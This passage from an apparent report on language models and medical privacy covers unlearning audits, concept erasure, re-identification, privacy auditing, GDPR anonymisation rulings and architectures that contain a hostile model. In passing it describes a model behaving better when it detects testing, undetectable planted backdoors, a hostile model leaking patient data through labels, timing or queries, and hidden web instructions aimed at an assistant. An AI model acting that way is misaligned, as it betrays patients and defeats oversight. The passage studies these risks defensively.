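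Ribero's team at Google therefore asked whether the model was closer to a safely retrained one or to the original. None of the approximate methods they tried passed the strict test, and only one, which uses random labels for the data the model is supposed to forget, passed the new test. The researchers used simplified versions of each method, so the results don't reliably rank them. Nachez notes in *Machine unlearning* that Google had not yet validated the new test on language models. Ribero also cites work showing that no method can perfectly match retraining by adjusting a finished model, because the weights depend on every step of the original training.

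*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, 2026) presents another audit, with experiments on images and Shakespeare's text. The audit can show that a claim of unlearning is false, but a claim that passes may still be false.

The hospital also faces a practical obstacle. To make a model forget particular patients, the developer needs to know who they are or have the texts that mention them, so the hospital would have to disclose a list of its patients to protect them.

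### Facts that no document states

Even if a developer found and deleted every document about a patient, the model might still contain the information. In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. No training example named the city, but the model could identify it as Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

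Balesni, Korbak and Evans reported in 2025 that models could not combine two invented facts from separate training documents unless they wrote out their reasoning, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a widely known one. The models were weaker than those of late 2026, so this limit may have changed. The result suggests that an obscure detail about a patient in the training data is most dangerous when it connects to something well known, such as a famous employer or a reported accident. Deleting the sentence that states the patient's identity would not remove that connection.

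### Erasing a kind of information

Unlearning usually targets particular texts or facts, while concept erasure targets a whole attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. A model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and concept erasure edits this list so that nobody can read the attribute from it.

A linear classifier multiplies each number in a representation by a fixed weight and decides from the total. *LEACE* (2023) proves that such a classifier can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average representation. This holds for any convex measure of error, including the usual ones. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation, so groups with the same average representation also have the same average score. With a convex measure, variation around that score cannot reduce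 the expected error.

The LEACE method makes the averages equal. It rescales the representation so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the attribute, and then undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that would make the averages equal, this one changes the representation least. The averages are exactly equal for the data the developer used to calculate the edit, but only approximately equal for new texts.

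The proof does not cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a model represents each patient by two numbers, each 1 or −1. The numbers are equal for patients with diabetes and different for everyone else, and all four combinations are equally common. Both groups then average zero on both numbers, so no linear classifier can separate them. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every patient with diabetes and −1 for everyone else.

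Neural networks can easily learn non-linear rules. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) described protection against them as largely an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that attackers could still partly recover attributes after earlier methods, including several designed to stop non-linear attackers. Their method trains an encoder to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence, which is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. They report that it resists non-linear attackers but makes the representation somewhat less useful. Because the encoder learns from a limited sample and training may not reduce the measure to zero, these results are evidence from tests rather than a proof like LEACE's. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026)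 still described the guarantees of previous non-linear methods as limited, and proposed a new method.

An older experiment shows how misleading such tests can be. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative. At the same time, they trained an adversary to predict the author's race from the network's representation, and trained the network to make the adversary fail. By the end, the adversary was right 49% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected by chance, so the information seemed to be gone.

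Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new attacker with the same design on the same data. It was right 56% of the time, and almost 60% on tweets that neither the network nor the attacker had seen. An attacker had reached 64.5% without the adversarial training, so the method had removed some of the information. But the original adversary's failure showed only that the network had learned to defeat that adversary. Similarly, a developer who reports that one trained attacker can no longer find patients' identities has shown only that the model defeats that attacker.

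### A model that has forgotten the person

Even if a developer overcame all these problems and removed an attribute so completely that no classifier of any kind could recover it, someone might still recover it by combining the remaining data with other information. In the example of the two numbers, the software could delete the second, and the first alone would then reveal nothing about diabetes. But if the second number had recorded whether the patient was over 60, anyone who knew the patient's age could supply it, multiply the two numbers and get the diagnosis.

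He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this is often unavoidable. They consider an attribute that is statistically linked to something the representation has to keep. If the representation is independent of the attribute overall but still useful for its task, it must reveal something about the attribute to anyone who knows the right answer to the task.

The medical example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the private attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of invasive treatment. In these images, 39% of patients with a collapsed lung had a tube, compared with 1% of the others, so the diagnosis alone reveals a good deal about who had one. After LEACE, an attacker with only the edited representation was worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis,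 the representation still revealed who had a tube. An auditor who tested the representation only on its own might have missed this and called the data safe.

He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that removes the attribute separately within each diagnosis. It restored most of the usefulness lost with ordinary LEACE, with little change in leakage. However, the curator has to decide in advance which related fact an attacker will know, and for a hospital letter that could be almost anything.

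The same difficulty is worse for a model that reads and searches. Even if its weights contain nothing about the rowing coach, the hospital could give it her letter, and a search could return a junior regatta report that names her and a petition she signed with other residents about the lift. The model could then work out that these three short texts are about the same person.

There is good evidence that models can reconstruct private information. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 matched most of the named customers in Ko and colleagues' tables to their anonymous records, even though the people were invented and no model could have learned about them in training. Perfect unlearning would not have prevented this. Private training might have, but only by making the models worse at reasoning in general.

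Premise 4 is therefore too broad. Developers can provably prevent a model from storing rare facts about people if they accept a much weaker model. Removing such facts later is less reliable, though the methods are improving. But the premise looks right about the reasoning that joins clues together. Private training, unlearning and concept erasure all act on particular records, facts or attributes. Matching two descriptions of a person, however, is much the same task as others a hospital wants a model to do, such as checking whether two letters concern the same patient or whether a new prescription conflicts with an old one.

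## What testing can and cannot show

Premise 5 of the argument against trust is that no available test can rule out a model using its ability to identify people. One successful attack shows that a text leaks private information, but failed attacks don't show that it is safe. If an attacker names the rowing coach from her anonymised letter and the hospital's records confirm the name, the letter reveals her identity. If the attacker fails, the hospital learns only that this attack failed. A newer model or a neighbour might still succeed. The same uncertainty is the main limit on the audit of Anthropic's published results.

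An apparently successful attack still needs checking. Someone has to confirm the name, which nobody could do for the Anthropic interviews. The attack also has to do better than guessing, and the census dispute was about whether it did. Failed attacks are harder to interpret, but enough of them do count as evidence.

### A thousand trials without a failure

Suppose a hospital has 250,000 letters, each about a different patient. It picks 1,000 at random, has its model anonymise them and pays a team to try to identify the patients. The team identifies nobody.

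If the team could identify a share p of all the patients, the chance that it would fail on all 1,000 letters is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is about 1 in 23,000 for p = 1%, so the hospital can dismiss a share that high, but it is 37% for p = 0.1%, which is too likely to dismiss. Statisticians usually use a threshold of 5%, which the formula reaches at p = 0.3%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that this team could identify no more than 0.3% of its 250,000 patients, but that could still be 750 people.

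A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible rate | People among 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 7,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 750 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 75 |

Sampling is not a practical way to bring the last column down to zero. If exactly one of the 250,000 letters were identifiable, the hospital would have to test 237,500 of them to have a 95% chance of including it.

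The calculation also treats each letter as a separate piece of evidence. But the model might fail on whole clinics, perhaps because it doesn't recognise the names of their buildings. If so, and if all 1,000 letters came from 20 clinics, the hospital has in effect run only 20 trials, and up to 14% of its clinics could have the fault. The sample must also resemble the text the model will process later. Random selection ensures this for ordinary letters, but not if outsiders can write text to defeat the model, as in the attack on the copy of Clio.

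The hospital can use the same arithmetic to test the model's own conduct, for example by checking 1,000 search logs for patients' names, but it has to allow for failures the test would miss. If the test detects a share s of failures and finds none, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3 divided by (s × the number of trials). A test that detects half the failures leaves a limit of 0.6% after 1,000 clean trials. When a model recognises a patient from its weights and never mentions it, s may be close to zero, and then clean trials, however many, are little evidence of how often this happens. A model that can tell a test from ordinary work may also behave better during the test, so its conduct may be unrepresentative even if the letters are representative.

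### People hidden by the average

An attacker's average success rate can be low even when a few people are almost certain to be identified. Suppose that ten of 10,000 hospital letters describe patients with very rare disorders, and the other 9,990 describe routine complaints. An attacker who identifies all ten rare patients and nobody else has a success rate of 0.1%. That figure is accurate, but it doesn't show that every patient with a rare disorder was identified. If the hospital tests a random sample of 1,000 letters, it might miss the problem altogether, because there is a 35% chance that the sample includes none of the ten.

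In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined published evaluations of defences that are meant to stop a trained model from revealing its training data, but that come with no proof that they work. Researchers usually test such defences by membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. In five case studies, the original evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten because they used weak attacks and did not measure leakage for the most vulnerable records.

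Aerni and colleagues also compared the defences with DP-SGD, which trains a model with noise. They tuned it to keep the model useful, which made ε too large for the formal guarantee to have any value. Even so, none of the five defences could compete with it under the stronger tests. As with the 2020 census, the evidence that the noise protected people came from tests, not from the formal guarantee.

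A better evaluation starts with the people who are easiest to identify. Census Bureau researchers, for example, reported separate results for people who differed from their neighbours. A hospital could similarly ask its testers to first try to identify patients with rare diagnoses, unusual jobs or reported accidents.

This still finds only the worst cases that someone thought to look for. A tester from another city, for example, might not recognise the broken lift as a clue. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its definition covers every possible record, however unusual.

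### Auditing a claim of differential privacy

A proof of differential privacy holds only if the software does what the proof assumes, and an audit is a way to check. In its basic form, it works like this:

1. The auditor invents a conspicuous record, called a canary, such as a patient with a made-up name and a random twelve-digit number.
2. The auditor runs the procedure many times with the canary in the data and many times without it.
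3. For each output, the auditor guesses whether the canary was in the data.
4. The auditor counts the true positives, where the canary was present and the guess was "present", and the false positives, where it was absent and the guess was still "present".

Differential privacy limits how far apart the two rates can be. The outputs that lead the auditor to guess "present" are a set of possible outputs like any other, so the definition applies to them:

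true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Rearranging this gives the smallest ε that fits the results:

ε ≥ ln[(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate]

Suppose the auditor does 1,000 runs of each kind and guesses "present" in 400 of the runs with the canary and 20 of those without it. The true positive rate is 40% and the false positive rate is 2%, so, leaving δ aside, ε is at least ln(20), or about 3. Some of the difference could be due to chance, but the auditor can still say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.5. If the developers had claimed that ε = 1, they would be wrong, because with that ε and a false positive rate of 2%, the true positive rate could not exceed 5.4%.

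The audit gives only a lower bound on ε. A result of 0.2 might mean that the procedure is very private, or that the auditor guessed badly or chose a canary that had little effect on the output. The number of runs also limits how high the bound can be. If a procedure published its entire dataset, ε would be infinite and the auditor would guess correctly every time, but 1,000 runs of each kind could prove only that ε was above 5.6.

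Nobody can train a large language model 2,000 times to check it. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, solved this by putting many canaries into a single run. The auditor writes, say, 1,000 canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores each canary, for instance by how well the model predicts it. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

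Before the audit, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. With δ at zero, differential privacy lets the model change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so the probability that a guess is right is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73% at ε = 1. An auditor who guesses about 200 canaries should then expect at most about 146 correct answers on average. An auditor who got 190 right could safely reject the claim that ε is 1 and conclude with 95% confidence that it is at least 2.4.

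*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes an alternative from 2024 in which the auditor sorts the canaries into sets, uses one from each set in training, and later guesses which one it was. Its inventors showed that this gives better estimates from a single run. The auditor only needs to be able to insert examples and look at the finished model.

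A hospital that trains a model on its own letters could audit the model by adding letters about a few hundred invented patients to the training set. The audit would cover only the training letters, not what the model can infer from a new letter.

Audits have caught errors in methods meant to protect privacy. *Backpropagation Clipping* proposed a new way of training with differential privacy that appeared to outperform the best existing methods by a factor of 30. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) independently audited the released software and found, with 99.9999999% confidence, that it did not provide the claimed privacy. They write that errors in proofs and software for differential privacy are "surprisingly common" and can be very hard to detect. Without the audit, a hospital could have adopted the method in good faith, relying on what looked like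 a mathematical proof.

### Limits of testing from outside

An auditor who can see only a procedure's outputs is doing black-box testing. To show that the procedure is not private, the auditor needs one counterexample: a pair of datasets that differ in one record, and a set of outputs whose probability differs too much between them. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) advises auditors to use very small datasets, such as one with no records and one with a single record, because the tests may need millions of runs and small datasets keep each run short.

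To show that the procedure is private, the auditor would have to check every pair of datasets. If a hospital records only whether each of 10,000 patients has diabetes, there are 2^10,000 possible datasets, and the procedure might fail on just one of them. *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting* (2025) therefore addresses the narrower task of testing a single pair, as earlier researchers did.

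Gilbert and McMillan (2018) proved in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that no black-box test, regardless of computing power, can decide in a finite number of runs whether a procedure is differentially private, if δ is zero and the tester knows nothing else about the procedure. For example, software that published a patient's file once in 10^30 runs, and never published it when the patient was absent from the data, would violate the definition for every ε, but an auditor could run it for centuries without seeing the violation.

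*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) restates that result and proves a stronger one. No black-box test can be sure of catching every violator, even if it never has to certify anything as private. Auditors can still catch particular violators, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

In practice, curators accept a small δ, so they can ignore a failure that happens once in 10^30 runs. But the failures that matter can still be far too rare to test for. VaultGemma's stated δ is about one in ten billion. If its training procedure completely exposed a passage once in a billion runs, the guarantee would be false, and an auditor would have to repeat the training about three billion times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

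Auditors can do better if they read the code, check the proof and test the parts separately. The 2020 guidelines warn that testing two stages of a system together may fail to reveal a bug in the first. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) makes a similar point about modern privacy software, which chains many components. It proposes a grey-box method, which uses some knowledge of the software's internals, as a kind of debugger for developers as they write the code.

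Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide behaviour in some trained models so that no test can find it, even if the tester has the weights and training data.

### PAC privacy

A conventional privacy proof is hard to give for a language model, because nobody can work out on paper how much one letter might change the model's output. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) proposes measuring the change by simulation and then adding enough noise to mask it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from machine learning theory.

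1. The curator picks a random half of the records, runs the process on them and notes the result. After repeating this many times, the curator calculates V, the variance of the results.
2. The curator chooses a limit on how much information the published number may carry about which records went into it. With bell-curve noise of variance N, the information is at most ½ × ln(1 + V/N), so the curator picks an N that keeps this below the limit.
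3. The curator secretly picks one more random half, runs the process, adds the noise and publishes the result.

Suppose a model reads the hospital's letters and reports what percentage of patients had trouble getting to their appointments. If the answers from different random halves typically vary by 0.4 percentage points, the variance V is 0.16. For an information limit of 0.1, the noise variance N has to be about 0.72, so the noise is typically 0.85 points. A figure of 20% might then come out as 19% or 21%, which the hospital could still use. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing whether a particular patient was in the secret half could be right at most 72% of the time after seeing the reported figure.

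For a plain count of patients, ordinary differential privacy would need much less noise than PAC privacy, because one letter can change the count by at most one. PAC privacy is meant for processes where nobody can establish such a limit. Xiao and Devadas add that it can also need less noise when the curator publishes many numbers at once. A method that has to cover the worst case may need noise that grows with the square root of how many numbers are published, while PAC privacy can often keep the noise constant.

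This guarantee depends on more assumptions than differential privacy does. It covers only secrets that come from the random process the curator simulated. In the example, the secret is which patients were in the chosen half, so a fact that would be revealed whichever half the curator picked is not protected. That includes the neighbour's illness that 100 patients mention, which differential privacy didn't protect either. The information limit is an average over the possible halves, so an unusual selection of letters could reveal more than the limit. A rare failure that never occurs in the simulations will not affect V, but the curator can reduce this risk by running more simulations.

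The method is also hard to apply to language models in practice. Running a thousand simulations on 5,000 letters each would mean processing five million letters, and the model would have to behave in the simulations as it does in the real run. The result also has to be something noise can be added to, such as a percentage or a list of scores, so this version of the method wouldn't work if the hospital wanted to release the coach's letter itself.

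### The evidence that regulators accept

Premise 5 is correct as stated, since no test rules out every use of the ability. But data protection law doesn't require ruling out every use. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data counts as anonymous if nobody can identify the people in it by "means reasonably likely to be used".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it does not have to be zero. A curator may disregard a method of identification that is impossible or illegal, or that would take disproportionate time, money and labour. To judge this, the curator must consider the data itself, who can access it, what other information is available and what technology exists or is reasonably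 foreseeable.

Several parts of the draft bear directly on the hospital's position.

- A dataset is anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it. An average of 0.1% would not be good enough if ten patients were easy to find.
- Curators should be wary of arguing that nobody would want to identify the patients. Motives change, and people can identify someone by accident.
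- A ban in a contract doesn't count as a ban in law and can only support technical measures. An instruction to a language model presumably counts for even less, because a model faces no penalty for ignoring it.
- The possible attackers may include rogue employees, neighbours, journalists, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies, depending on the circumstances.

The draft also sets out three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meets all three is safe to treat as anonymous. If it fails any of them, it needs further analysis. Whole letters would probably fail at least one, because each is a separate, detailed record. The hospital would then have to show that the letters still don't single anybody out. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

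The UK's motivated intruder test assumes that the attacker wants to succeed, which avoids the argument about motives. In Bloomberg Government's *Anonymization at Crossroads as AI and Global Laws Pose Hurdles* (2025), lawyers at Freshfields write that Britain wants a more pragmatic approach but its legal standard is still tied to the EU's. They advise organisations to attack their own anonymised data regularly.

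The same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After a Spanish bank failed, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It sent some of them to the accounting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning that anyone with additional information could still link them to the people who wrote them. The court held that such data is not always personal for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the writers. But the Board could identify them when it collected the data, so it still had to tell them in advance who would receive their comments.

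Independent researchers may be able to treat the hospital's letters as anonymous even though the hospital can't. The EDPB's draft gives a nearly identical example. For the company that runs the hospital's language model, the letters are personal data, because it processes them on the hospital's behalf and their legal status is therefore assessed from the hospital's perspective.

Regulators have also considered when a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous, a question the EDPB addresses in Opinion 28/2024. According to the summary by France's data protection authority, the CNIL, in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a model is anonymous only if it is highly unlikely that anyone could identify the people in its training data from its weights or extract their data by asking it questions. This test concerns what a model has stored, so a model could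 pass and still be very good at identifying the coach from her letter.

The CNIL's method for checking a model is close to the statistical position. In most cases, developers must attack their own model, starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones. A quick test that makes the model repeat its training data is enough to show that the model stored some of it, but a developer whose test extracts nothing can't conclude that the model stored nothing. Resistance to one kind of attack is no evidence of resistance to another. In one of the CNIL's examples, a hospital adapts a language model to its medical reports and finds that simple questions extract personal data from the model's earlier, public training material. The hospital may stop there and assume that its patients' data is equally easy to extract, or keep testing to find out.

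### A low risk score that did not help

In September 2026, Italy's data protection authority applied the GDPR's test to a medical database that IQVIA Solutions Italy, part of an international health-data company, claimed was anonymous. It fined IQVIA €7 million. The database held health information on about a million patients of 800 family doctors, according to the EDPB's official English summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026).

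The authority disagreed. Each patient had a code that stayed the same over time, so anyone with the database could follow one person through years of diagnoses, prescriptions and vaccinations. Combined with year of birth, sex and location, the code made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify them by reasonable means. The database also directly identified about 3,370 patients and included health data for about 3,080 of them. IQVIA has 120 days to comply with the law if it wants to continue, unless the doctors anonymise the records themselves under the authority's conditions.

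*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that IQVIA had commissioned two assessments that rated the risk of re-identification as low, one of them using k-anonymity. The authority replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave people identifiable through the rest, which is the weakness Cohen found in the edX file. Hennis also reports that doctors had typed the direct identifiers into free-text fields. The software didn't remove them, and IQVIA had not checked what it was extracting. A simple search of the text for names and addresses could have found many of them, which makes the low risk scores look even less useful.

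The authority held that the ability to re-identify patients was enough, regardless of the company's intentions. The ruling on the Spanish bank did not help IQVIA either, because IQVIA had designed the system that collected the records and the authority did not accept that it was merely a recipient. *CNIL Fines IQVIA EUR 5 Million Over Health Data* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that IQVIA had tried a similar argument in France. The French fine, announced in May in the CNIL's *Health data* (2026), was mainly for failing to respect safeguards on two other databases.

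The database was badly prepared, so the case doesn't show that regulators would reject a careful release backed by strong tests. IQVIA has also reserved the right to appeal. But a hospital can't expect a favourable score to protect it if the score doesn't cover all the data.

### A standard that moves with the attackers

All these legal tests depend on what attackers can do, so the status of the same data can change over time. The EDPB's draft states that the likelihood of re-identification typically rises over time. If that likelihood is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again, and the responsible organisation is accountable for how it uses the data. The draft recommends periodic reassessment wherever possible, but it doesn't require organisations to redo assessments they made under the regulators' previous guidance, from 2014.

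Language models most affect the part of the test that concerns disproportionate effort. In 2014, identifying the person behind an anonymous interview might have needed days of skilled work. Li's agent did it in minutes at almost no cost. The EDPB counts web searches and hired help among the possible means of identification, so a curator can no longer rely on the recipient's lack of skill or time.

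Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, argues that the difficulty extends beyond identifying people. Many laws give extra protection to sensitive data such as medical records, but software can infer illnesses from ordinary data such as shopping records. People keep discovering new inferences of this kind, so nobody can list in advance which data is sensitive. The hospital likewise cannot list in advance every detail that could identify someone.

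The CNIL advises developers to recheck their conclusions regularly, and they may have to notify the authority of a leak within 72 hours. But a developer is not necessarily at fault if it tested its model properly, documented the tests and then suffered an attack made possible by an unforeseeable advance. If courts apply the same reasoning to anonymised text, a hospital that releases letters now may find it hard to use that defence, because search-enabled agents have improved so quickly that a better one in two years' time is foreseeable.

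## Placing the guarantee outside the model

The first premise of the argument against trust, that a model must read private information to protect it, is true when the model's job is to rewrite letters. But reading a letter harms a patient only if something from it gets out, so the hospital could control what leaves the model instead of judging the model itself. We can test this design against the worst case, in which the model recognises every patient and someone has trained it to reveal as much about them as it can.

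### A hostile model that can only choose a label

Suppose the hospital wants to know what its 10,000 patients complain about most. It writes a list of eight labels, such as "waiting times", "parking" and "other", and sets up the following system.

1. Software gives the model one patient's letters at a time, with no search tool and no memory of other patients.
2. The model returns one label from the list. If it returns anything else, the software records "other".
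3. Ordinary code, with no language model in it, counts how many patients received each label.
4. The code adds random noise to each of the eight counts and publishes the results.

The published counts are differentially private whatever the model does. To prove this, suppose one patient's letters change in any way. The model may give that patient a different label, but every other patient's label stays the same because the model is never given the changed letters when it labels anyone else. So at most two counts change, one falling by 1 and the other rising by 1.

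The code uses Laplace noise with density (ε/4)e^(−ε|x|/2), which is twice as wide as the noise for a single count. When a count changes by 1, the likelihood of any published value changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Two counts change, so the likelihood of the whole set of eight numbers changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) × e^(ε/2) = e^ε. This bound is the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0. If the model picks its labels partly at random, the bound holds for each label it might have picked, so it also holds for the average over all of them.

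At ε = 1, each published count is within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. Suppose the model tries to expose the rowing coach by giving only her the label "parking". The true count for parking is then 1 instead of 0, but the hospital might publish −3 or 5 in either case. An attacker who knows about the trick can improve the odds of guessing correctly about her by a factor of at most 2.7.

The proof does not cover accuracy. A hostile model could label every complaint "parking", and the hospital would publish useless figures. Staff who are allowed to see the letters could detect this by labelling a sample themselves.

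### What the proof assumes

The hospital has to enforce several conditions in code, because a hostile model would exploit any gap.

- Each patient contributes one label, however many letters they have. Otherwise the ε values of a patient's letters would add up.
- Each label depends on one patient's letters alone. A model that remembered the coach could label the next 5,000 patients "parking" if she had a blood disorder and "waiting times" if she didn't. Training the model on the letters beforehand creates the same problem, because its weights then carry information about every patient into every label.
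- The label is the only output. With a search tool, the model could put the coach's name in a query. It could also spend ten seconds on patients with HIV and one second on everyone else, which would tell anyone who could time the computer who had HIV.
- The list of labels doesn't leak anything. If an analyst read the letters first and added the label "broken lift on the fourteenth floor", the list alone would show that a patient had written about it, whatever the count.

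Even when all these conditions hold, the neighbour whose illness 100 patients mention is unprotected. A hostile model could reveal the illness by labelling all 100 of them "parking".

### Urania: finding topics that nobody listed

With a fixed list of labels, analysts can answer only the questions someone thought of in advance. Clio can discover new topics, but its privacy depends on several models following their instructions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the same job whose privacy guarantee does not depend on how the models behave.

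1. A model summarises each conversation separately, and software turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A differentially private program chooses the centres of the clusters, and each conversation joins the nearest one.
3. Code adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops the clusters that seem too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Code counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
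5. A model writes a description of the cluster from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step receives no conversations, so anything it writes is post-processing and can't weaken the guarantee. In the earlier steps, the models handle one conversation at a time and can influence only a limited number of counts, as in the example with eight labels. The keyword list also needs protection, so Liu and colleagues built it either from public chats or by applying a differentially private selection method to the private ones.

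The ε values of these steps add up. The researchers ran Urania on a public collection of chats and compared its descriptions with those from their own simplified copy of Clio. The table shows what share of the copy's topics Urania also found. The totals include an ε of 1 each for the cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| Total ε | Largest change in an attacker's odds | Topics also found |
|---|---|---|
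| No noise | no limit | 91% |
| 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
| 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| 8 | about 3,000 times | 27% |
| 5 | 148 times | 8% |

Working only from keywords lost about a tenth of the topics, and the noise caused the rest of the loss. At the strictest setting, Urania produced about 300 clusters instead of 3,700. The loss is also uneven. When the total ε fell from 17 to 14, the number of descriptions fell by 11% but the share of topics found fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering program leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which. Some loss is unavoidable, because a system that reliably reported a complaint made by one patient would not be private.

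When another language model had to choose between the two systems' descriptions, it picked Urania's 62–70% of the time. This is weaker support than it looks, because both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored their descriptions separately.

Urania's privacy guarantee covers individual conversations rather than everything a person contributes. Someone with 20 conversations in the data has a total ε of 100 even at the strictest setting, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting whole users as an open problem. Annamalai and colleagues' attack on a simplified Urania suggests that a loose ε may still protect people in practice.

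Google has since used Urania to study conversations in which people ask its image model, Nano Banana, to create or edit pictures, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). Other researchers are trying to recover more detail under the same kind of guarantee. *SHIP* (2026), one recent attempt, compares its method with five earlier ones, including Urania.

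### Replacing the honest curator

Someone still has to hold the raw text while the code counts and adds noise, and the proof doesn't stop that party from reading it. Google built a system meant to keep data on people's phones private, even from Google. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The system relies on trusted execution environments, hardware-protected areas whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read. They also allow remote attestation, which lets an outsider learn which program is running inside. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hardware signs a cryptographic hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the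 fingerprint with that of the expected program.

A phone encrypts its data before uploading it and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A separate program, also in protected hardware, holds the decryption keys and releases them only to programs on the list. One of the listed programs runs a small language model from Google's Gemma family on a single upload, for example to classify the transcript of a voice recording by topic, and then wipes the model's working memory. Another counts the results and adds noise. Google's analysts receive only the noisy totals.

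The policy fixes ε, δ and the number of times an upload may be used, but not the model's instructions, because the guarantee doesn't depend on them. Even if Google told the model to look for one particular person, the noise would still hide that person's contribution. A working system therefore already relies on the argument about the hostile model.

Google publishes the source code, so anyone can rebuild the programs and compare fingerprints. A public log lists the approved programs and policies, and a phone uploads data only if its policy and the key-holding program are both in the log. To give one person a weaker policy, Google would have to publish that policy where everyone could see it.

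Planted data, which defeated the copy of Clio, is much less useful here, because the noise on each total hides one upload even if an attacker wrote all the others. But the attacker can still learn about that upload if any setting is calculated from the uploads without added noise. In an example from Cheu and colleagues, the system bases the amount of noise on how many categories a typical upload falls into, using the 83rd percentile. Suppose an attacker surrounds Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, of which 82 fall into one category and 17 into two. Alice's upload is then the 83rd of 100, so the percentile is 2 if she is in an embarrassing second category and 1 if she isn't. The attacker could tell which from the amount of noise. Google's system avoids the problem by estimating the percentile with differential privacy, using a random sample of uploads that it leaves out of the main count.

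The guarantee covers only one upload, so for someone whose phone contributes every day for a week, ε is seven times the stated value. Users can't verify that Google deletes old uploads on time, and they have to assume that the hardware manufacturer isn't helping Google. Protected hardware can also leak information through side effects such as timing and patterns of memory use. Analysts lose most of the detail, since they see how common each topic is but can't read a description of what people said.

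### Showing the model less

Another approach is to withhold information from the model, which challenges the first premise. A patient's phone could choose the letter's label itself, sometimes replace it with a random one, as in randomised response, and send only the label. Neither the hospital nor any model it ran would ever receive the letter.

Accuracy is even lower than with a yes-or-no question. With eight labels and an ε of 1, the phone sends the true label only 28% of the time and each of the other seven about 10% of the time. If 10,000 patients are spread evenly over the labels, the hospital's estimate for each label is typically off by about 180, compared with about 3 when trusted code adds noise to the totals instead. The model must also be small enough to run on the phone, which Cheu and colleagues say limits the quality of the labels.

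An assistant that acts on a patient's behalf needs exact data, such as the patient's real address when booking a taxi, so adding noise doesn't help. The hospital can instead use information-flow rules, in which ordinary code tracks where each piece of data came from and controls where it may go. If a patient asks for a taxi to an appointment, the code could give the booking assistant only the address and the time. The booking assistant is never given information about the patient's blood disorder, so it cannot reveal it even if the taxi firm's website contains hidden instructions to ask about the patient's health.

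The rules also have to cover information that leaks indirectly. Suppose an assistant searches for "buses" if a letter mentions diabetes and for "trains" if it doesn't. Neither query contains a word from the letter, but anyone who knows the code can tell from either one whether the letter mentions diabetes. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats everything computed from a user's data as that user's data, including a fixed phrase that a program chose because of something in the text. The paper mentions two other systems, CaMeL and FIDES, that track data through an agent's Python code and enforce rules on which tools may receive it.

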